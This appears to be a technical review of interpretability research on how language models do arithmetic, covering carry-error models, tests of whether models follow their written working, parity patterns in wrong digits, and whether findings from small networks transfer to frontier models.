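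Balter and colleagues' own control experiment undermines this conclusion. They trained a fourth adapter on the general format of written working, without the arithmetic of any particular method, and it too almost always did harm when it changed a result, though they give no counts. This adapter didn't force the model to use columns, decomposition or rounding, so its damage can't come from overriding a choice between them. They acknowledge that the artificial working itself seems to disrupt the model, but they still call this a disruption of routing.

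A simpler explanation is that the models multiply most accurately when they write their working in their own style, and less accurately when they imitate another. One could test for a router by training an adapter on problems that are each paired with the most suitable method, using the same artificial format. If choosing the right method matters, this adapter should do clearly better than the three that each use a single method. If it does just as badly, the format is more likely to be the cause of the lost accuracy.

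The researchers also compared the directions in which the adapters changed the weights. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, pairs of adapters for different methods averaged 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one. They see this as evidence that the methods occupy distinct parts of the model. However, two adapters for the same method, trained with different random seeds, reached only 0.26 and 0.15, so most of each change seems specific to the training run.

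### Whether a model uses what it writes

Hong and colleagues altered partial products in the long multiplications that three open models (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B) wrote out in a fixed format. For 62 × 79, for example, they might change 9 × 62 = 558 to 561. A model that adds the new number to 70 × 62 = 4340 should then write 4901 instead of 4898. The researchers altered each of the two partial products in turn, and counted the model as following its working if at least one of the new sums was exactly right for the altered numbers.

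This rule is lenient because a model could pass while using only one of the partial products, but it is also strict because a model that uses the altered number and then adds incorrectly counts as not following the working. The table combines this result with a check of whether the partial products in the original working add up to the final answer.

| Share of problems | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
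|---|---|---|---|
| Working adds up, model follows it | 12.2% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Working adds up, model doesn't follow it | 7.9% | 23.6% | 15.8% |
| Working doesn't add up, model follows it | 26.2% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Working doesn't add up, model doesn't follow it | 53.7% | 10.2% | 23.8% |
| Correct answers | 34.7% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

When the written working added up, Llama still didn't follow it in 39% of cases, Qwen in 29% and Gemma in 23%. Working that adds up therefore does not reliably show that the answer came from it.

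According to the main text, these figures come from a probe that Hong and colleagues trained to predict the outcome of the alteration test, but an appendix suggests that they come directly from the test. If they come from the probe, its errors could make them inaccurate. Across the study's three tasks, the probes were right on 83% to 91% of new cases.

The probe reads the model's hidden state just before the model writes the sum. It might have learned only to detect whether the model was about to get the answer right, so Hong and colleagues compared cases where the model followed its working to a wrong answer with cases where it reached the right answer without following its working. The probe's average score was higher in the first group for both models, so it does pick up more than correctness. The averages were 0.59 and 0.34 in Qwen3-8B, and 0.60 and 0.50 in Gemma.

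They also checked whether the model attends to the written partial products while it writes the sum. For each model, they selected the five attention heads that best predicted the result of the alteration test on training problems. On new problems, attention agreed with the test in 78% of cases for Gemma, 73% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. Assuming that Qwen always follows its working would be correct in 66% of cases, so attention to a number is weak evidence that the model uses it.

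The larger Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B, with 80.5% of answers correct, but it followed its working in only 45.6% of cases. Hong and colleagues rightly do not infer a trend from one additional model. A larger model might ignore its written working because it does not need it. In Sato's tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave the right product immediately for 93% and 97% of pairs up to 99 × 99. Even if all their errors fell on problems with two-digit factors, they would still have got 92% and 96% of those right, well above the accuracy of the newer Qwen3 models, which had to write out long multiplication. The models and settings differ, but the fixed format may well have lowered accuracy, as the artificial working did in Balter and colleagues' experiment.

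Repeating the alteration test on five-digit factors would be more informative. These small models could hardly multiply such numbers without written working, so they should depend much more on the partial products they have written. If a model still wrote the original answer after a partial product was altered, it would have either computed the product internally or detected the altered number and corrected it.

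Hong and colleagues also trained the models to follow their working more closely. In one version, they fine-tuned each model only on those of its own responses in which the two checks agreed, whether or not the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4% for Gemma and from 34.7% to 46.0% for Llama. Some of this gain may come from selecting responses with correct addition, which are more likely to end in the right answer.

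To test whether training had changed the calculation itself, the researchers again replaced the written partial products with wrong values in the cases where the checks indicated an improvement. Averaged over the three models, the replacement changed the output in 29% of these cases before training and 72% afterwards. Training can thus make a model depend more on the steps it writes, although these tests covered only small open models and products that the models could often have produced without writing any steps.

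## What wrong answers reveal about the method

Different methods of multiplication tend to fail in different ways, so a pattern in a model's mistakes can help identify its method. The most detailed account of such a pattern so far is *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which attributes most errors in addition to a noisy estimate of the carry.

### A noisy carry

In one example, a model added 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where 7 + 9 + 2 = 18. That digit should be 8 if nothing carries in from the column to its right, and 9 if a 1 carries in.

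The parts of the three numbers to the right of that column add up to 899,060, which is less than a million, so the carry is 0. Wen and colleagues propose that the model only estimates this amount, as about 0.899 of a million, and then rounds down. They call the exact value the carry potential. If $s_k$ is the column sum and $r_{k-1}$ the carry into column $k$, then

$$\Phi_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{s_{k-j}}{10^j},\qquad r_{k-1}=\lfloor\Phi_k\rfloor,\qquad \hat r_{k-1}=\lfloor\Phi_k+\epsilon\rfloor,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

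where $\hat r_{k-1}$ is the carry the model uses and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In the example, noise of at least 0.101 would turn the 0 into a 1.

With $\delta$ for the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi)=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers carries that come out too low, the second those that come out too high. With $\sigma=0.05$, the value that Wen and colleagues fitted, the error in the example has a probability of about 2%. At a carry potential of 0.99 the probability would be 42%, and at 0.5 practically zero. Errors should therefore cluster near whole numbers.

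The fractional part of the carry potential is the remaining digits of the correct answer read as a decimal, here 0.899060. So a digit is at risk when the digits after it are close to 000 or 999.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with the open model Qwen3-4B, counting only the first wrong digit in each answer. At the middle position they examined most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors in Qwen3-4B, and about 70% in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The fitted noise grew from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

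They also trained probes on the last layer to read the column sum and the carry potential. Digits calculated from the two readings were right 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it to 90.5%. This suggests that the model computes the carry less reliably than the column sum, although the carry may also be harder for a probe to read.

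Their intervention is weaker evidence about the method. They pushed last-layer states from the region where the model writes 4 with a carry of 1 towards the region where it writes 5 with a carry of 2. Borderline cases switched digits after a smaller push than clear ones. But whatever method the model uses, a push towards states that produce a 5 should make a 5 more likely, and borderline cases should switch first.

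A model that checks only one digit ahead for a carry would also make errors near whole numbers. When adding two numbers, it can't determine whether a column that sums to 9 will pass on a carry. But the two explanations predict different patterns of error within that range. With noise of 0.05, the error rate is 4% at a carry potential of 0.91 and 49% at 0.999. A model that uses only the 9 should have the same error rate at both values.

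### Addition errors in production models

Production models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to add pairs of numbers, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They found many "close carry" errors, in which the model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. The models also often misaligned the numbers, shifting one by a few places before adding. Together these two types explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

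Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments. Claude typically shifted a number by three places and Gemini by one, the same as the number of digits in each model's tokens.

Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, but a reasoning model can still write hidden working first, and carry errors also occur in written working. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined the written four-digit multiplications of small fine-tuned models. The typical errors it lists include single wrong digits and wrong carries where a column totals 9 or 10. So carry errors in these close cases don't alone show whether a model calculated an answer within its forward passes or in written working.

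### Products with the wrong digit but the right parity

In *Close enough?*, William Bolton, Bezawit Tilaye and Huw Day tested whether the noisy-carry model also works for multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. These included every pair of one- and two-digit factors and random samples of the larger sizes. The models had to continue a bare prompt such as "47 × 36 =" and could write at most ten tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps.

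For 47 × 36 = 1692, the carry potential is 4.2 for the tens column and 4.92 for the hundreds. If the noise were 0.05, as in addition, the carry into the hundreds column would be 5 instead of 4 about 5% of the time, making the answer 1792. A wrong carry into the tens column would be extremely rare.

Errors on two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B did not follow this pattern. The best fit had a noise level of 0.13 and an $R^2$ of −1.74, so its squared error was 2.74 times that of a flat line at the average error rate.

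The poor fit rules out noisy carries as the only source of error, but they could still be one of several. The formula has no term for a wrong partial product or column sum, and it predicts almost no errors midway between whole numbers. If the model often got partial products or column sums wrong, the formula would fit poorly even if carries were as noisy as in addition. Adding a constant rate of other errors to the formula would have made the test more informative.

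Bolton and colleagues did find a different pattern. Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). A random wrong digit would match in four cases out of nine, or 44.4%. For units digits the rate was 89.8%, but that is less impressive because most products are even, and a baseline that allows for the model's preference for even digits gives 79.1%.

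| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

In the highest columns, by contrast, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one. The share was 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands, compared with about 20% for random wrong digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that accumulated carry noise caused this, but a model that only estimated the size of the product would make the same mistakes without using carries. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were only 1.1% away from the correct product on average, and an answer that close will rarely miss the leading digit by more than one. Writing 301,000 instead of 298,000, for example, is an error of 1% and puts the leading digit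 off by one.

### Does Qwen track parity?

Bolton and colleagues infer that the model stores whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself. They connect this to the periodic features that other researchers have found in open models.

The effect itself is almost certainly real in Qwen3.5-2B. The errors aren't independent, as the paper acknowledges, because each digit the model writes depends on the ones before it. Many problems also share a factor. But even if the 3,542 errors counted as only 100 independent ones, 92.7% would still be nearly ten standard errors above chance.

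It is much less clear that the effect is general to language models, since Llama and Gemma don't show it. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two may be so inaccurate that many of their answers are close to guesses. However, 91% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong hundreds digits on products of two three-digit numbers had the right parity, even though it got only 26.5% of those products right. Gemma got 40% of two-digit products right. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference between Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma either, because both use a separate token for each digit. Higher accuracy doesn't seem to strengthen the effect, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model is more accurate than the larger one but shows the effect less.

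The link to periodic features is also less direct than it looks. A feature with period 2 distinguishes even products from odd ones, which determines only the parity of the units digit, so it can't distinguish 1692 from 1682. To get the parity of the tens digit right, the model needs to know whether the tens column total, including the carry, is even or odd. Here that total is 24 + 21 + 4 = 49. Knowing the remainder of the product after division by 20 would also be enough. The model must therefore have at least part of the carry right in most of these cases.

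The errors may instead arise only when the model converts a total into a digit. In Bai and colleagues' small network, the final state separates even digits from odd ones more simply than it separates the digits within each group. If Qwen used a similar code, noise could turn a 9 into a 5 after the multiplication was finished. But then its addition errors should preserve parity too. In the related model Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found mostly off-by-one errors, which always change parity. Running long additions on Qwen3.5-2B itself would quickly test this.

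Bolton and colleagues made no internal measurements and left probes and patching to future work. A researcher could add a third probe, for the parity of the column total, to the pair from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. If it worked even when the model wrote the wrong digit, the next step would be to reverse the parity signal and see whether the model's answer changed from 1692 to one with an even tens digit.

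### Confident first digits and uncertain last ones

In 2024, Gambardella and colleagues measured models' confidence in the first and last digits of a product. They ran Llama 2 and Mistral on each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and counted how often each digit appeared. For products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B's average confidence was 0.86 in the correct first digit but only 0.13 in the correct last digit. Mistral-7B's averages were 0.99 and 0.22. Each average covers only ten problems.

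Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models round the factors. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the right first digit. In rare cases rounding can't work. The square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 starts with a 9, but the square of the next whole number starts with a 1.

Computing the last digit of 592 × 392 requires only 2 × 2, yet the two Llama 2 models wrote the 4 in only about 20% of runs. Their most common output at that position was a marker that ends the text. So they often got the answer's length wrong, which is a different problem from being unable to compute the last digit. This may partly explain why supplying the correct earlier digits helped.

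Later results suggest that the weakness came from those models or their training rather than a general limit. The two fine-tuned models in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* rarely missed the last digit but struggled with the middle ones. The paper attributes this to the number of input digits a shortcut needs, which is two for the last digit and most of them for a middle digit. Even the first digit can need more than two, since 93 × 47 = 4371 but 90 × 40 = 3600. By 2026, Qwen3.5-397B could also get the middle digits right without written working.

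### What each method predicts

Each of the methods below would tend to give different wrong answers to 47 × 36 = 1692.

| Possible method | How it fails | Pattern in the errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised products | The model recalls a neighbouring product | Correct answers to similar problems | 1656 (46 × 36) |
| Heuristic neurons | Another number gets more support | Answers that fit many of the same rules | 1656 (also even and divisible by 36) |
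| Rough size and exact last digit | The estimate is slightly off | Small multiples of 10 | 1702 |
| Column totals with noisy carries | A carry is off by one | Off-by-one digits, mostly before digits close to 00 or 99 | 1792 |
| Separate neurons for each column | One group of neurons fails | One wrong digit, with no preference for close ones | 1622 |
| Column totals with a separate parity signal | The model keeps only the parity of a digit | Wrong digits with the right parity | 1652 |
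| Sum of partial products | The model leaves one out | Errors equal to a partial product | 1482 (without 7 × 30) |
| Sum of rows | The model misaligns a row | Errors that match a shifted row | 423 (282 + 141) |

Researchers have seen some of these failures, though not always in multiplication without written working. Baeumel and colleagues found the separate groups of neurons while studying addition. Balter and colleagues examined the written working of Qwen models they had fine-tuned. Among the wrong answers, they found 20 missing partial products but no dropped carries. The small network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* failed differently, by adding correct partial products incorrectly. That kind of failure doesn't predict any particular wrong answer.

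A single wrong answer is usually consistent with several methods. Either memory or heuristic neurons could produce 1656, and either a poor size estimate or a parity signal could produce 1652. Telling the methods apart takes hundreds of errors on problems chosen so that each method would produce different wrong answers.

### A digit-swap study through an API

Bai and colleagues measured how changing one input digit affects each answer digit in networks whose internals they could inspect. A tester could adapt this to a production model using only its answers. The problems should be hard enough that the model gets perhaps half to nine tenths of them right without written working, because if it never failed, the changes in its answers would only reflect the rules of multiplication. A pilot with three-, four- and five-digit factors would show which size is suitable.

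If four-digit factors turn out to be suitable, the tester could draw 400 random problems and make eight variants of each by replacing one digit at a time, which takes 3,600 requests including the originals. For each combination of input digit and answer digit, the tester would count two kinds of error. A missed change occurs when the answer digit should change but doesn't, and a false change occurs when it should stay the same but changes. With 400 pairs per combination, the standard error of either rate is at most 2.5 percentage points if every pair counts toward that rate, and this limit is higher if only some do.

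Changing the hundreds digit of a factor can't affect the last two digits of the product, so 4738 × 3651 = 17,298,438 and 4838 × 3651 = 17,663,538 both end in 38. A model that gets the first product right but ends the second in 48 has made a false change. Missed changes in the middle of the answer would suggest that the model isn't using all the digits it needs there, as in Bai and colleagues' failed network.

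Since the model writes from left to right, an early mistake can affect every digit after it. The main analysis should therefore stop at the first wrong digit in either answer. Some APIs let the tester start the model's reply with the correct earlier digits. But those digits contain information about the factors, so the tester should report results from such tests separately.

If the API returns log probabilities, the tester can also detect changes too small to alter the answer. Let $x$ be the correct digit before the swap and $y$ the correct digit after it. With $P$ and $P'$ for the model's probabilities before and after, the shift towards the new digit is

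$$D=\left[\log P'(y)-\log P'(x)\right]-\left[\log P(y)-\log P(x)\right].$$

A positive value means the swap moved the model in the right direction. The comparison is cleanest for pairs whose answers begin with the same digits, because the text before the digit in question is then the same. The comparison also requires both digits to appear in the API's list of likely tokens, and with three-digit tokens they often don't.

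Changing one digit in some problems can test the noisy-carry model. In 3651 × 4738 = 17,298,438, the digits after the 2 are 98438, so the carry potential is very close to the next whole number. Changing 3651 to 3661 gives 17,345,818, where the digits after the 3 are 45818 and the carry potential is much further from a whole number. With noise of 0.25, the noisy-carry model predicts a wrong carry into the hundred-thousands column in about 48% of cases for the first problem and 5% for the second. A few hundred such pairs, matched for the size of their digits and the number of carries, would show whether this difference in error rates exists. The test should also cover middle digits, because a rough estimate of 17.3 million would also get the 2 wrong.

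The tester could look for Bolton and colleagues' parity effect in the same data. The chance level should come from the digits the model writes in each column, since models can favour some digits over others. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to name the last number in a list. It correctly named 1.05, but when the last number was 8.26, it gave the preceding number, 1.81. The uncertainty estimate should group all variants of one problem, because they share most of their digits.

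Tokenization needs checking first. Bie and colleagues inferred from how the token count rose with a number's length that Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits in threes and Gemini 2.5 uses one token per digit. With three-digit tokens, changing one digit replaces the whole token, and a four-digit factor splits into tokens of different lengths. GPT-5 was noticeably better at adding long numbers when their length was a multiple of three, so factors with three or six digits would suit models with three-digit tokens better.

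In the main test, researchers should turn off reasoning and tools, ask for only the product, and discard any reply with more tokens than the answer requires. A few more runs on the same problems would serve as controls.

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Repeat each original problem | Measures how often an answer changes without a swap |
| Reverse the order of the factors | Separates effects of a digit's place value from effects of its position in the prompt |
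| Allow written working | Shows how the errors change when the model can write intermediate steps |
| Allow a code tool | Shows what tool use looks like in the results |

The model may still make errors in the tool condition. In Bie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution got some additions wrong, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly. If the errors in the main test and the tool condition are almost the same, the tester should suspect that a tool was running in both.

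Before using the method on a closed model, the tester should try it on small networks whose internals researchers have already examined. Someone who sees only the answers could try to tell a network with accessible column totals from one without them. If they can't do this when the networks have similar accuracy, there is little reason to trust the same inference about Claude or GPT.

Even a successful study would measure only how the answer depends on the input. It couldn't show whether the model combines 7 and 6 in an attention head or an MLP, or whether it stores their product at all. Two networks that split the factors differently can respond identically to every swap. Errors near whole-number boundaries would support some form of imprecise carrying, but couldn't show that the residual stream contains a carry potential. The results would also mainly describe the problems the model fails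 on, and it may use another method on the ones it gets right. The tester also couldn't fully rule out hidden working or tools, since the evidence against them comes from the provider's own settings and token counts.

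## Which small-model findings could hold in a frontier model

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, so they often have to assume that it multiplies the way a smaller or more open model does. This assumption is safer for some findings than for others. An internal code for last digits could well appear in almost every language model, but the roles of individual attention heads can change from one training run to the next.

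### What has to match

A finding is more likely to carry over if the two models share the conditions that produced it.

| Condition | Small multiplication networks | Open models in the neuron studies | Closed production models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit order | Units first or leading digit first | None, because the answer is one token | Leading digit first |
| Tokens | One digit each | Up to three digits | Published for some models, otherwise estimated from token counts |
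| Training data | Multiplication problems | Mostly ordinary text | Mostly secret |
| Training objective | Next token, sometimes with extra help | Next token | Next token, then further training with few public details |
| Written working | None in the final test | None | Off only if the provider allows it |
| Architecture | One to twelve layers | Up to 80 layers, no mixture of experts | Usually secret |

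Production models write the leading digit first, so they can't simply reuse the schedule of Bai and colleagues' network, which writes the units digit first.

Tokenization can change what a network learns even when the problems stay the same. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on six-digit additions. When tokens had up to three digits, a probe could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the number embeddings. When most six-digit numbers had their own token, the probe did no better than chance. Their explanation is that each three-digit token of the answer is a remainder after division by 1000, so the network has to learn remainders. The problems don't require this if the whole answer is one token.

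The training text matters too. For models trained on web pages, Fu and colleagues found that replacing the numbers in each text with numbers from other texts lowered the probe's score for the last digit from 85 to 29, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Outsiders don't know how much arithmetic a closed model's training data contained, or in what form. The training objective is just as important, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer network failed or succeeded on the same problems depending on which objective they used.

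Whether a model writes out its steps is the easiest condition to overlook. A closed model that writes out its partial products may never use the circuit that researchers found in a network that multiplied without writing out steps.

Residual connections can determine whether a code appears at all. Fu and colleagues could not read remainders from their LSTM until they added these connections, which let each layer add to a running total, as in a transformer. The LSTM's score then rose to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for the last digit. Current language models generally have residual connections, so they probably meet this condition.

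It is less clear what happens in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so a neuron that detects products between 150 and 180 can contribute only when the router picks its expert. Patching is also harder to interpret, because a changed activation can send the token to different experts in later layers. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. studied only models without experts, and outsiders usually don't know whether a closed model uses experts.

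### Similar representations in different models

The best evidence that models resemble each other comes from how they represent numbers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Michal Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they worked out which numbers have similar vectors. These patterns matched better across models than the patterns for 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces.

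They also split the embeddings into waves and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. The match is perfect partly because they chose the largest cutoff at which all eight models agreed. The overlap is still impressive, because there are about 500 possible frequencies.

Štefánik and colleagues gave models multiplication prompts such as "The result of 12 × 13 is" and trained a probe that represents each possible answer as a set of sine waves. The probe read the correct product with more than 80% accuracy. For problems that three models had answered wrongly, the researchers then pushed the activations towards the wave pattern for the correct product, which fixed up to 30% of the errors. This suggests that the later layers can use such a pattern. It doesn't show how a model gets from two factors to a product, because the researchers supplied the answer.

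"Universal" is probably too strong for these results. All the models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so the comparison doesn't cover models with single-digit tokens, such as Qwen. The study also left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits. That would exclude OLMo 2 32B, which didn't fit the wave pattern in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

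Larger models may also have codes that smaller ones lack. The table shows how well Fu and colleagues could read remainders from number embeddings. As before, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Remainder after division by | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
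| 3 | −3.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| 7 | −9.4 | −10.2 | 84.4 |
| 9 | −6.9 | 10.5 | 92.0 |

Remainders after division by 9 would be useful for multiplication. The factors in 4738 × 3651 leave remainders of 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 6, so the product must also leave 6. A model that knew seven of the product's eight digits could nearly always work out the missing one from this remainder. There's no evidence that DeepSeek-V3 does so, but a frontier model could use a method that would be impossible to find in GPT-2.

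DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, but its result concerns the embeddings, which come before the first layer and therefore before any expert. The result doesn't show what the experts do with the embeddings, so it doesn't settle whether the findings extend to that architecture.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same algorithm?

Models can represent numbers in the same way but calculate differently. For example, networks A and B from the earlier comparison could use the same vectors for 47 and 36 but split the problem differently.

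Research on this question has mostly used modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could produce a different algorithm, and that some networks ran several at once. Besides the Clock, which turns one number's position by the other's angle, they described a method they called the Pizza. It adds the two positions as if they were arrows from the centre of the circle. For angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the result is

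$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)=2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The arrow's direction depends only on the sum of the two angles, which is what the network has to compute. But the arrow gets shorter as the numbers move apart on the circle, and it vanishes when they are on opposite sides. The Pizza's points therefore fill a disc, while the Clock's always stay on the circle and form a ring.

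In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. The inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a disc in both. They also compared hundreds of circuits statistically and concluded that the two designs learn the same algorithm. In a third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, the inputs formed the surface of a doughnut. They count this as the same family because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc.

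Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly you describe the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a standard search procedure, which one program can implement with a list and another with a queue. Similarity at that level is scientifically interesting, but researchers couldn't use it to predict which layer of a closed model to patch or what effect the patch should have.

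Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) describe a closer parallel to long multiplication in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 small transformers, mostly on problems with 5 to 15 digits, and 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million. An automated search found the same steps in all 27 of those 29 that could add. The network adds each pair of digits, ignoring carries. It also sorts the columns into those that will carry, those that won't, and those that sum to 9 and so depend on the column to their right. It then combines these labels to get the final carries.

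However, the networks used different heads for the same step, had different numbers of backups, and settled the carries at different times. A claim like "head 2 handles carries" wouldn't transfer even between networks this similar, though a claim about the steps would.

The researchers looked for parts of an algorithm they had already worked out from some of these networks, which makes agreement easier to find. But they also checked that those parts were enough on their own. In a five-digit network, keeping 48 of the 152 components preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none.

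Quirke and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, and the one available comparison suggests their findings may not hold there. Their networks compute carries explicitly, whereas the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 shows no carry step. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Haiku was adding only two short numbers, each a single token. Tracing Haiku on a sum of two ten-digit numbers would show whether it also switches to explicit carries when a rough estimate is no longer enough.

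### The findings one by one

| Finding | Where it appeared | Best reason to expect it | Best reason to doubt it | Likely in a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic digit codes | Small multiplication networks and pretrained models from several families, up to 671 billion parameters | Very different models have them | OLMo 2 32B doesn't fit the pattern, and most of the evidence concerns the factors | Yes for the factors, unclear for the product |
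| Heuristic neurons | Six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar features for addition | All the products fit into one token | Yes for short products, but probably not enough for long ones |
| Attention that stores and retrieves digit pairs | Two versions of one two-layer network | A digit-by-digit method has to bring the pairs together somehow | A large model can collect a whole number at one position first | Perhaps the general idea, but not the same layout |
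| Carry ring | One training run of a six-layer network | The network writes the leading digit first, and patching changes its digits | The network needed spaces between digits, and larger tokens create far larger carries | Unclear, and unlikely in this form with three-digit tokens |
| Parity-preserving errors | Strong in one small Qwen model, weaker in two others | Parity is easy to read in every pretrained model probed | Llama and Gemma don't show the effect | Not as a general rule |

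Another result by Štefánik and colleagues raises the doubt about digit pairs. Llama 3.2 1B splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, and their probe could read a number's second-to-last token from the state at its last token with 99% accuracy. Attention may therefore be able to fetch much of a factor from a single position, whereas the heads in Bai and colleagues' network have to attend to each digit separately. The probe's accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, so this may not work for very long factors.

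The carry ring would be hard to scale to three-digit tokens because the carries could be too large. Satariyan and colleagues found carries from 0 to 30 arranged around their ring. If a model treated each three-digit token as one digit in base 1000, multiplying two six-digit numbers could produce a carry of 1,997. Neighbouring points on the ring would then be less than a fifth of a degree apart, which is too close for a noisy network to distinguish. The model would need several rings, like the circles with different periods in its number embeddings, or it would have to handle the digits within a token separately. A frontier model with single-digit tokens wouldn't have this problem.

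Differences in tokenization seemed a possible explanation for why the parity effect appears in some Qwen models but not in Llama. *Close enough?* tested this by putting spaces between the digits so that Llama would process them one at a time, as Qwen does, but the effect still didn't appear. Until someone finds it in a stronger model from another family, it's best to treat the effect as a fact about some Qwen models.

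### Large open models as substitutes

Researchers could study the largest open models instead of extrapolating from a two-layer network to Claude or GPT. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind closed ones. That estimate measures general ability, and two equally capable models could still multiply differently. A stronger reason to study open models is that Qwen3.5-397B gets about nine in ten four-digit products right without written working, so it must contain some procedure worth finding.

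Internal studies of arithmetic have barely reached this scale. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from Llama3-70B, which dates from 2024 and is much smaller. For DeepSeek-V3, Fu and colleagues used a linear probe on the embeddings of 1,000 numbers. This test takes very little compute because it uses only a small part of the weights and doesn't require running the model. It can show what information the embeddings contain about each number, but not how the model uses that information to multiply.

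Patching requires running the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.5-397B alone take up about 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. Quirke and colleagues trained each of their small networks in an hour or less on a single, fairly old GPU.

Once the model is running, a coarse search is manageable. For a model with 60 layers and a problem of ten tokens, patching every layer and position would take 600 short runs per pair of problems, or 60,000 for 100 pairs. Patching each neuron separately would take far more runs. In the later half of Llama-3-8B alone, it would take about 229,000 per pair.

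Naganna and colleagues reduced this with a method called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another problem as

$$(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $m$ measures the change in the answer's probability. A single backward pass through the network provides the gradient for all neurons at once. They then did the exact test only on the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer, or about 32,000 runs per pair. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes. That is a questionable assumption for carries, which jump from one whole number to the next, and for routers that switch between experts.

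If large open models from three developers all used the same steps for four-digit products, it would be reasonable to expect those steps in a closed model with similar tokenization. Finding the steps in only one open model wouldn't be enough, and if the three models used different steps, there would be no good reason to expect the closed model to match any particular one.

### A test of transfer

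Researchers should start with the easiest comparison, which is to give the open and the closed model the same few thousand problems, without written working or tools, and compare their answers digit by digit. Similar accuracy would be weak evidence that the models multiply the same way, and so would failing on the same problems, since some problems are hard for any model. Identical wrong answers are better evidence, especially if they are more common than the two models' overall error patterns would predict. If the models have similar accuracy but make clearly different errors, there's little point in testing that pair further.

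The next step is to find the circuit in the open model with patching, then use it to predict something surprising about the closed model. For example, the open model might compute the carry into a column from only the two columns to its right, a multiplication version of the limited lookahead that some researchers have proposed for addition.

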